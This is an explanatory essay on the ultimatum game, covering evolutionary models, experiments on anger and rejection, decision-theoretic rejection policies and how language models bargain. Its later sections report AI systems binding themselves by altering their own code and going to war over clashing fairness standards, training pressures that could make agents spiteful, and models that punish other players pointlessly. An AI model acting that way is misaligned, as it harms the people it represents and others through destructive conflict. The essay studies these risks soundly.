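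Under the same learning rule, competing proposers in the simulated market game soon offered nearly everything, as real ones did, but simulated ultimatum play stayed far from the textbook outcome for a long time. When Roth and Erev started the simulations from the behaviour they had observed in four countries, the simulated populations diverged much as the real ones had. The rule is more convincing because it fits both games, not only the ultimatum data, but it doesn't explain why the countries differed at the start.

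Rand, Tarnita and colleagues relied more heavily on chance in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (2013). Each of their 100 simulated players has an offer and a minimum acceptable offer, and plays everyone else in both roles. Higher earners are more likely to reproduce, but under weak selection the difference is small, so demanding responders can last a long time. A mutant gets a new offer and minimum, each drawn at random between nothing and the whole pie. Proposers who face such varied responders do well to offer more than most of them require. In an accompanying experiment, people who were less certain how well others were doing made higher offers and demanded more. This fits the idea but doesn't show that uncertainty caused either.

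### When rejecting earns better offers

In the models so far, a rejecter never earns more than an accepter. *Fairness versus reason in the ultimatum game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) changed this by letting proposers sometimes find out what a responder has accepted before. Each proposer has a usual offer, but offers less if he knows that the responder has accepted less. Accepting a small offer therefore earns a little money now but can lead to worse offers later. In the paper's simulations, fair offers evolved.

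The $5-or-$2 game shows how much information is needed. Suppose a proposer recognises the responder's type with probability *s*. He offers $5 to a known rejecter and $2 to a known accepter, so being a rejecter is worth $3 more when he recognises her. When he doesn't, she loses $2 if he happens to make a low offer. Rejecting pays overall if

3*s* > 2*x*(1 − *s*),

where *x* is now the share of uninformed proposers who offer $2. Even if all of them do, rejecters earn more once *s* is above 40%. If half of them do, 25% is enough. And as rejecters become more common, uninformed proposers also do better to offer $5.

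Meeting only one's neighbours can also help rejection survive. Suzuki, Okamoto and Arita (2015), in *Emergent Dynamics of Fairness in the Spatial Coevolution of Proposer and Responder*, found that clusters of generous proposers and demanding responders can spread across a grid, because the demanding responders reject stingy offers from nearby proposers, who then earn nothing. Once a cluster has taken over, though, responders no longer gain from setting a high minimum offer, and offers fall again.

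### Which models fit the data

Akdeniz and van Veelen rebuilt several of these models and found that much of the apparent fairness came from how the models handled mutation. In the model of Rand and colleagues, mutants' offers and minimums average half the pie, whatever their parents' were. Selection keeps both below half, so mutation tends to push them up. When Akdeniz and van Veelen replaced these mutations with steps of up to a tenth of the pie in either direction, average offers and minimums fell considerably. With small mutations, the model of Gale and colleagues also needed far more noise to produce the same offers as before.

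Weakening selection can still raise the averages to the levels found in experiments, but with no selection at all they would be half the pie, because half is the middle of the range. Simulations with very weak selection also fail to match real populations in other ways. When mutations are rare, the members of a simulated population are nearly identical at any one time, while the population drifts across the entire range. Real populations vary more internally and differ less from one another. Offers and minimums also move almost independently in the simulations, whereas real proposers tend to offer more where responders demand more.

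The distribution of responders' minimum acceptable offers provides a further test. If a higher minimum never earns more than a lower one, the lowest should be the most common and each higher one rarer, however much noise there is. Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled eight studies in which responders stated their minimum or decided on every possible offer. Contrary to this prediction, fewer minimums were below a quarter of the pie than between a quarter and a half.

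They also considered whether rejections could simply be errors by selfish people. Such people would accept an offer of zero half the time, because they gain nothing either way, and would accept any positive offer more often than not. In pooled data from 11 other experiments, the estimated acceptance rate for offers of zero was below half, and people rejected some low positive offers more often than they accepted them.

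Noise can raise the average minimum, but it can't easily explain why a minimum of 40% should be more common than one of 5%. A benefit from rejecting, such as better offers later, could explain it. This is the best argument for the model of Nowak and colleagues over the other two, but it doesn't show that reputation was the benefit. The argument also assumes that errors don't favour particular minimums. And it compares the end point of a model with the behaviour of people in a laboratory, who may be following habits that benefited them in different kinds of bargaining.

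Akdeniz and van Veelen's own version of the reputation model also has a gap, because it treats the probability that proposers know the minimum offer a responder will accept as fixed. In reality, that probability would depend on what each side wants to reveal. As it approaches one, responders can demand nearly everything, and proposers do best to agree. Akdeniz and van Veelen think offers stop at half because proposers can commit themselves more easily than responders can, but their model doesn't include this difference.

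A newer model casts some doubt on whether rejection must bring better offers in order to evolve. In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Schank and Miller (2026) simulated small groups whose members need time between births as well as resources, and whose proposers know nothing about responders. In one large mixed population, offers evolved to about 20% of the pie and minimum acceptable offers to 11%. In small groups, both came close to the experimental averages of 41.5% and 27.1%, and the distribution of minimums had a shape similar to that in experiments. Schank and Miller argue that groups with generous offers grow faster because they waste fewer resources on rejections, while the wait between births limits what a stingy proposer can gain. But the result depends on how much food is available. With a surplus of 4% or more and long intervals between births, offers in the largest groups often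 fell back to the level of the mixed population.

### Anger as a commitment

Rejecters in the reputation model benefit because proposers expect them to reject. This is the advantage of precommitment, which Schelling analysed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but first bets someone $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, so the seller does best to accept $16,000, provided he knows about the bet and the buyer can't call it off. The bet is risky because the seller may have made a similar bet on a higher price, in which case neither can give way.

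People rarely have time to arrange such a bet before a stranger makes them an offer. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can serve the same purpose. One of his examples is a thief who wants a $200 briefcase whose owner would lose $300 in earnings by going to court. If the thief knows that the owner cares only about money, he can safely steal the briefcase, because the owner will let the matter drop. If he knows that the owner would be furious enough to sue anyway, he does better to leave the briefcase alone, and the owner loses nothing. In the same way, a responder whose anger would make her reject $2 may never receive such an offer.

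This works only if other people can detect the disposition and it is hard to fake. Someone who looked fierce but accepted anything would do even better than a real rejecter, because proposers who believed the act would offer her $5, and she could still take $2 from the rest. If faking were easy, such people would multiply until proposers stopped paying attention to how fierce anyone looked. Frank argues that people can't fully control their expressions and that their acquaintances learn what they are like. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite a 2018 experiment by Boris van Leeuwen and colleagues in which people could predict with some success who would reject, even without knowing anyone's reputation.

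In most ultimatum experiments the proposer can't see the responder, so her anger can't improve his offer. According to Frank's theory, she rejects unfair offers anyway because she can't switch off a disposition that serves her well elsewhere. The theory is hard to test in the ordinary game because a responder who wanted revenge or equality would also reject them.

### Rejecting when the proposer loses nothing

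The impunity game separates these possibilities. A responder who rejects an offer gives up her own share, but the proposer keeps his, so rejecting makes the outcome more unequal. Someone who wants equality or effective punishment should accept, while someone whose anger overrides these aims might still refuse.

*The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (Yamagishi and colleagues, 2009) studied the impunity game, in which the proposer keeps his share even if the responder rejects the offer. In this game, 30–40% of responders rejected unfair offers, compared with 60–70% in the standard ultimatum game. The rate was similar when the proposer would never learn of the rejection, so responders weren't merely sending a message. Yamagishi and colleagues concluded that anger or moral disgust commits people to act consistently, even when doing so achieves nothing in that instance.

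Participants might still have cared what the experimenters thought of them. To test this, Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, had students in Hefei decide alone in a cubicle, with the money in an envelope, and drop the sealed envelope into a ballot box. When neither the proposer nor the experimenter could know what they chose, 31% rejected an offer of 2 yuan out of 10. When either of them could know, between 53% and 59% rejected it. So concern for appearances explained a good part of the rejections, but not all.

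Anger may not explain all of the remaining 31% either. In an unpaid questionnaire, 26% of the students in the fully private condition said they would reject 9 yuan out of 10. Some may have been confused or reluctant to take money from a stranger. The proposers were also fictitious, though the students had been told they were real.

Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, used real proposers and got a very different result. In Utrecht, 156 students, half proposers and half responders, played 48 rounds with changing partners. The game switched between ultimatum and impunity every 12 rounds, but only the responders knew which they were playing. Proposers could offer an even split or keep 80%, and they learned only their total earnings, at the end. Responders therefore had no reason to expect lower offers in one game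 than in the other, and couldn't build a reputation by rejecting.

Responders rejected 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and only 6.5% in the impunity game. Yet they reported more anger at unfair offers in the impunity game, where the average was 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4. Facial electrodes on some responders picked up slightly more frowning after unfair offers, but frowning didn't predict who would reject in the ultimatum game. Responders who showed more concern for other people's payoffs in a separate test rejected 46% of unfair ultimatum offers, while more individualistic responders rejected 27%.

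Buskens and colleagues conclude that people reject to affect what the proposer gets, and that anger accompanies this wish but doesn't drive the decision. The gap between 33.3% and 6.5% is strong evidence for the first claim, because the same people faced both games. The evidence about anger is weaker, because responders rated their feelings only after all 48 rounds, and each received only about 20 unfair offers, which limited what the facial and brain measurements could detect.

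The experiments also differ in ways that may explain the conflicting rejection rates. Each student in Hefei made one paid decision about one offer, while those in Utrecht faced the same unfair split repeatedly. Someone who angrily gives up her share the first time may decide to keep it by the tenth. The Utrecht result is therefore better evidence of settled behaviour than of first reactions. Some people do seem to reject in anger even when it can't hurt the proposer.

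Frank's theory doesn't require rejections in the impunity game, however, where the proposer keeps his money either way. To deter a low offer, a responder has to be willing to give up money to make the proposer lose his. Threatening to reject wouldn't deter a proposer who would keep his money anyway. A desire to punish that arises only when punishment is possible would protect her just as well in the ultimatum game, and would cost her less in the impunity game.

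## Rejection as a policy: decision theory and bargaining by AI systems

A responder may get better offers because proposers expect her to reject low ones, but she loses money each time she rejects one. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose, disagree about whether rejecting can be rational because they disagree about what she should count as a result of her choice.

Suppose offers come in whole dollars and the responder is offered $1 of a $10 pie. On causal decision theory, the standard view, an agent should choose whatever action causes the best outcome. Nothing the responder does now can raise the offer, so she should accept. Subgame perfection rests on the same reasoning. On evidential decision theory, she should choose the action that would be the best news to learn she had taken. That also favours accepting, because she has already seen the offer and rejecting it would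 tell her nothing new about its size.

Two other theories give the responder a reason to reject if the proposer based his offer on a prediction of what she would do. Under functional decision theory, she should treat her choice as the output of a procedure and count its effects on anyone who predicted her by working through that procedure. Under updateless decision theory, she should still follow the policy that was best before she saw the offer.

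The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. In the $5-or-$2 game, suppose the proposer judges correctly with probability *a* whether a responder would reject $2, and offers $5 only to those he thinks would. A responder who rejects $2 gets $5 when he judges her correctly and nothing when he doesn't, or 5*a* on average. One who accepts gets $2 when he is right and $5 when he is wrong, which averages 5 − 3*a*. Rejecting is the better policy if

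5*a* > 5 − 3*a*, that is, *a* > 5/8.

When the proposer predicts with 90% accuracy, rejecters average $4.50 and accepters $2.30. The theories differ on what a rejecter should do in the remaining 10% of cases, when the proposer has misjudged her and offers $2. A follower of causal decision theory would have signed a binding contract beforehand to reject low offers, but without one she takes the $2. An updateless agent rejects it even without a contract. If she made an exception whenever a low offer arrived, her policy would be to accept, and a good predictor would have known that.

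None of this helps a responder whose policy doesn't affect the offer she gets, as in an anonymous experiment, where the proposer knows only how people in general behave. In *Ultimatum Game*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky grants that people don't know each other's algorithms, but suggests that they may have evolved to act as if they did. As support, he cites Falk and colleagues' finding that fewer responders reject a low offer when the proposer had no choice, though some still do.

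### Why stop at $5?

The same reasoning supports much greedier policies. Suppose a proposer who follows causal decision theory can simulate an updateless responder, and finds that she rejects everything below $9. He offers her $9, because keeping $1 is better than keeping nothing. So far the argument gives her no reason to demand only $5.

An updateless proposer could also adopt a policy of never offering more than $1. If this proposer meets a responder who insists on $9, both get nothing. Each would like to have committed first, but it isn't clear what "first" would mean when each is predicting the other. Yudkowsky says nobody has derived a formal solution, and proposes an informal one.

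Suppose the responder thinks $5 is fair. She always accepts $5 or more, and accepts a lower offer *q* with probability

*p* = (5/(10 − *q*))^1.01.

If the exponent were exactly 1, the proposer would expect 5/(10 − *q*) × (10 − *q*) = $5 whatever he offered. Because the exponent is slightly larger, he loses a little by offering less than $5. She accepts $4 about 83% of the time, so that offer is worth 0.832 × 6 = $4.99 to him. She accepts $2 about 62% of the time, so that offer is worth $4.98. He has no reason to make a low offer, but if he makes one, perhaps because he honestly disagrees about what is fair, they usually still reach a deal.

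Yudkowsky compares this with how people behave, using acceptance rates from Calvillo and Burgeno's *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (2015). In their second study, 306 students in California each responded online to 20 offers, four of each size, knowing that a random few of them would be paid.

| Offer | Accepted under the rule | Worth to proposer | Accepted by students | Worth to proposer |
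|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | 20% | $1.80 |

The students came close to the rule at $4 but were much harsher on lower offers. Responders in *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* were harsher still, accepting 17% of 8:2 splits and 11% of 9:1 splits. Yudkowsky suggests that this harshness makes up for softer responders. If most people accept $3 with a probability of 70%, a proposer who offers them $3 earns $4.90 on average, slightly less than the $5 from an even split. But if more than one responder in 14 accepts $3 with a probability of 90%, the average across all responders rises above $5, and proposers should start offering $3. The others then have to reject $3 more often to keep it from earning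 more than an even split.

That could explain the pattern, but so could ordinary anger. Calvillo and Burgeno also found that students who were better at resisting tempting wrong answers in a reasoning test accepted more offers. The correlation was only 0.14, but it suggests that most people who rejected offers weren't working out a policy.

### What the rule costs

If a proposer sincerely believes that $4 is fair, about one deal in six falls through under Yudkowsky's rule, and the two players together lose $1.68 on average. Yudkowsky proposed the rule after Stuart Armstrong had proved that no bargaining solution can both avoid all waste and remove agents' incentive to lie about their preferences. Refusing every offer below $5 would also deter low offers, but it would leave both players with nothing even if they disagreed by only one cent.

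The rule also takes the fair split as an input. Yudkowsky mentions the Shapley value, which divides a gain according to what each player adds to it on average. Here each player gets half, because neither can get anything without the other. But a responder who thought her fair share was $9 could use the same formula with 1 in place of 5. She would accept an even split only about 20% of the time, and the proposer would do best to offer her $9.

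Yudkowsky answers that proposers should resist such demands by also acting at random. Against a responder who rejects everything below $9, a proposer can offer $9 at most 55% of the time and $1 otherwise. The responder then averages at most $4.95, which is less than the $5 she could get by demanding half. But the proposer averages at most 55 cents, when he could have had $1 by giving in. Resisting therefore pays only if it deters responders from making such demands.

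Finally, the proposer has to know the responder's policy or be able to predict it. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes an employee at a financial technology company who told the boss in advance that the chance of staying would be 100% after the best possible performance rating, 90% after an average one and 50% after a warning. The rating was average, and the employee stayed after the roll of a ten-sided die. A commenter noted that responders in ordinary ultimatum experiments can't make such an announcement. Even when they can, the proposer can reply that he has already locked in an offer of 20%. The responder then has to either take the money or carry out a policy that was announced too late to change the offer.

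### Is rejecting an offer a threat?

Many people who like this rule also believe that one should never give in to threats, because giving in encourages more of them. In July 2026, LessWrong users debated whether the two ideas conflict. A proposer who plans to keep $9 wants more money and isn't trying to hurt anyone. The responder tells him that she will reject any offer below $5, leaving them both with nothing. Rejecting would hurt her too, and she says she will do it only because she expects him to give in. That looks like a threat, so it isn't obvious why he should give in to it.

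One reply is that a threat is a departure from some default. A mugger leaves his victim worse off than if they had never met, whereas a responder who rejects an offer only leaves the proposer without a deal. But nobody has found a generally accepted way to pick the default. And if having no deal is the default, a responder who insists on $9 isn't threatening anyone either.

Others appeal to standards of fairness from outside the game. They argue that insisting on half is legitimate because people generally accept an even split, while insisting on $9 is extortion. On this view, the payoffs alone can't settle what is fair. If Bob says that each apple is worth two units of utility to him and one to Alice, he may only have chosen a different scale. This reply distinguishes insisting on $5 from insisting on $9, but only between players who share a standard.

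An agent can also give up the maxim and give in to threats only some of the time. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and can either swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver who goes straight gets 5 if the other swerves, the one who swerves loses 1, and each loses 100 in a crash. If they tossed a coin to decide who swerves, each would average 2. A driver who faces someone committed to going straight can swerve 97% of the time. The other driver then averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than he would get from the coin toss. So a driver who nearly always gives in can still make threats unprofitable, provided the person making the threat can foresee the 3% chance of refusal. The calculation again depends on having a fair outcome for comparison, in this case the coin toss.

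### Commitment races

AI systems might be able to inspect each other's commitments and to bind themselves more firmly than people can, for instance by changing their own code. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that these abilities could make bargaining more dangerous. An agent that looks only at the consequences of its actions will give in to a credible commitment it has already learned about, and will exploit others who would do the same. Such agents therefore want to commit before they learn what others have committed to, which may be before they have thought the matter through.

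Kokotajlo imagines two artificial general intelligences, AI systems with broad abilities at or above human level, that each resolve to punish bullies severely. One considers it bullying to demand anything beyond the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. The two standards can produce different splits, so when the systems meet years later, each regards the other as a bully and they go to war.

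Kokotajlo's argument relies on game theory and invented cases, and he presents it as strong claims "weakly held". One objection is that any system clever enough to be dangerous would see the trap. He replies that the pressure to commit early applies before a system is that clever. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that artificial superintelligence could easily solve the problem. Within days its writer reported a possibly fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster. Yudkowsky's rule has a similar advantage, since players whose ideas of fairness differ slightly lose only a few deals.

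The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, gives a simpler example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. They could promise to back down if the demands clash, but then each would have a reason to exploit the other's promise by demanding more.

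The group prefers a remedy called a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. In the ultimatum game, the players might arrange to get $1 each after a rejection but keep making the same offers and demands as if they would get nothing. Rejections would then cost them less, and they wouldn't have to agree on what is fair. The difficulty is keeping them from demanding more when they have less to lose. The group is still working out when agents would accept such an arrangement, and its proposals are mostly theoretical.

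### Policy and spite

A spiteful responder wants the proposer to lose money, while one with a policy of rejecting low offers need not. If each dollar he loses is worth *σ* dollars to her, a spiteful responder values accepting a share *s* of the pie at *s* − *σ*(1 − *s*) and rejects anything below *σ*/(1 + *σ*). With *σ* = 0.5 her minimum is a third of the pie, which an observer could easily mistake for a policy. The two kinds of responder behave differently when rejecting can't influence offers, for example because everyone knows that a machine picked the split at random. The spiteful responder still rejects low shares if the proposer stands to lose money, whereas someone who rejects only to get better offers accepts them.

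In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss how AI systems might become spiteful. Training might favour spite because others give way to a spiteful agent, much as anger might commit a person to rejecting unfair offers. If developers select whichever agent scores highest in a group, harming rivals helps an agent win. A system might also copy retaliation from people, or learn to punish in one setting and keep punishing in others where it serves no purpose. Spite makes destructive conflict more likely because a spiteful agent minds the damage less. The researchers therefore suggest selecting agents on absolute scores and filtering out examples of pointless retaliation.

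Macé and colleagues also see a risk in making a system less spiteful, because other agents that know about the change may offer it worse deals. They expect this effect to be small, since other agents may not know or may have already fixed their own policies. This is a judgement, and their 2023 report contains no experiments.

Later experiments with language models provide some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. In a game from *neuralFOMO* (2025), Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to lower its opponent's score after an aggressive move. That might be spite, retaliation or an attempt to come out ahead. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), small models could pay to punish others in a group project, and several punished the members who had contributed most. In the models where this was strongest, it appeared in the first round, before anyone had punished them,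 so it wasn't retaliation but may have been confusion about the game.

### How language models play

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six language models with $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 to divide. They also varied whether the prompt described each player as a person or an AI, and ran each combination 50 times. As responders, the models stated the lowest share they would accept.

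| Model | Mean offer | Mean minimum acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 mini played much as the textbook predicts, which isn't necessarily good play, because people don't play that way. When it advised a person on dividing $10 with another person, it suggested offering about 3.5%, yet Calvillo and Burgeno's students rejected four in five offers of 10%. Mistral and the smaller Llama made the opposite mistake by offering more than half, usually explaining that this would make acceptance more likely. In one case Mistral advised keeping $1 and offering $9 to another AI.

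A model's average offer is a poor guide to how it would bargain in a particular setting, because the same model's offers can vary widely. Llama 3.3 offered more than 90% of a $10 pie when it played for itself against another AI, but only about 20% when it advised a person. Larger pies lowered the offers of four models, raised Gemma's and did not change GPT-5 mini's.

These were small or older models answering single prompts with no real money at stake. Tests of newer systems in the ultimatum game itself are scarce. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026) compared nine models and found average offers between 20% and 60% of the pie. R1-Distill, the only one trained specifically to reason, rejected offers of 10 to 37 points in over 95% of games and accepted those of 40 or more. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and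 colleagues (2026) found that letting models reason before they answer pushes them towards maximising expected value in gambles, but R1-Distill's rejections show that a reasoning model may still turn money down.

The evidence on stronger models comes from other games. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) gave models a private payoff to maximise. Fable and Opus answered every question about the payoffs correctly, yet Fable chose the action that was worse for itself but better for the group in 97.9% of the relevant decisions, and Opus did so in 46.3%. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 divide camping supplies with another group. When the other side threatened to walk away, Opus offered to accept a split worth 37 points to the two groups together. The other side would have agreed to Opus's own 39-point split if Opus had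 repeated it. This is a single case, but it is the kind of concession a negotiator hopes to get by threatening to walk away.

A language model that makes generous offers may still accept unfair ones. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, found that Gemma-7B offered nearly half but accepted any positive amount. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, compared the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B under generous and selfish prompts in the dictator game. When they pushed its activity in the generous direction during the ultimatum game, however, both its offers and the lowest offer it would accept rose. Pushing the other way lowered both. This direction may therefore have more to do with equal treatment than with kindness, at least in this one small model.

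### An agent that accepts everything

A low minimum can be expensive for the person an AI agent bargains for. Yudkowsky gives the example of a used car worth $5,000 to its only seller and $8,000 to its only buyer, so a sale creates $3,000 of value to divide. If the seller's agent had GPT-5 mini's average minimum, it would accept as little as about $5,007. With Mistral's minimum, it would hold out for about $6,400. The first agent never loses a sale by demanding too much, but a buyer who knows its minimum has no reason to offer more.

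Buyers could find out a model's policy more easily than a person's. Anyone with access to the same model can make it thousands of offers and see which ones it accepts. Its policy then affects the offers it gets, which is necessary for rejecting low offers to pay.

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), copies of GPT-4.1 represented three groups and voted on plans. Under majority rule they passed 15 of 24 plans, all of which left some group worse off. When all three had to agree, they passed only two, both of which benefited everyone. The veto protected each group from losses but left most games without an agreement. In later games with another model, representatives vetoed every plan that would have reduced their group's points and approved every plan that helped all three. A purely selfish player would also refuse such losses, whereas an ultimatum-game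 responder who turns down $2 is refusing a gain in the hope of a larger one.

People seem willing to let a machine reject offers for them. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) surveyed 2,658 people in Britain and the United States about language models that play on a person's behalf. Respondents considered it no less appropriate for a machine to reject an offer than for a human to do so. They also considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than the same offer from a human.
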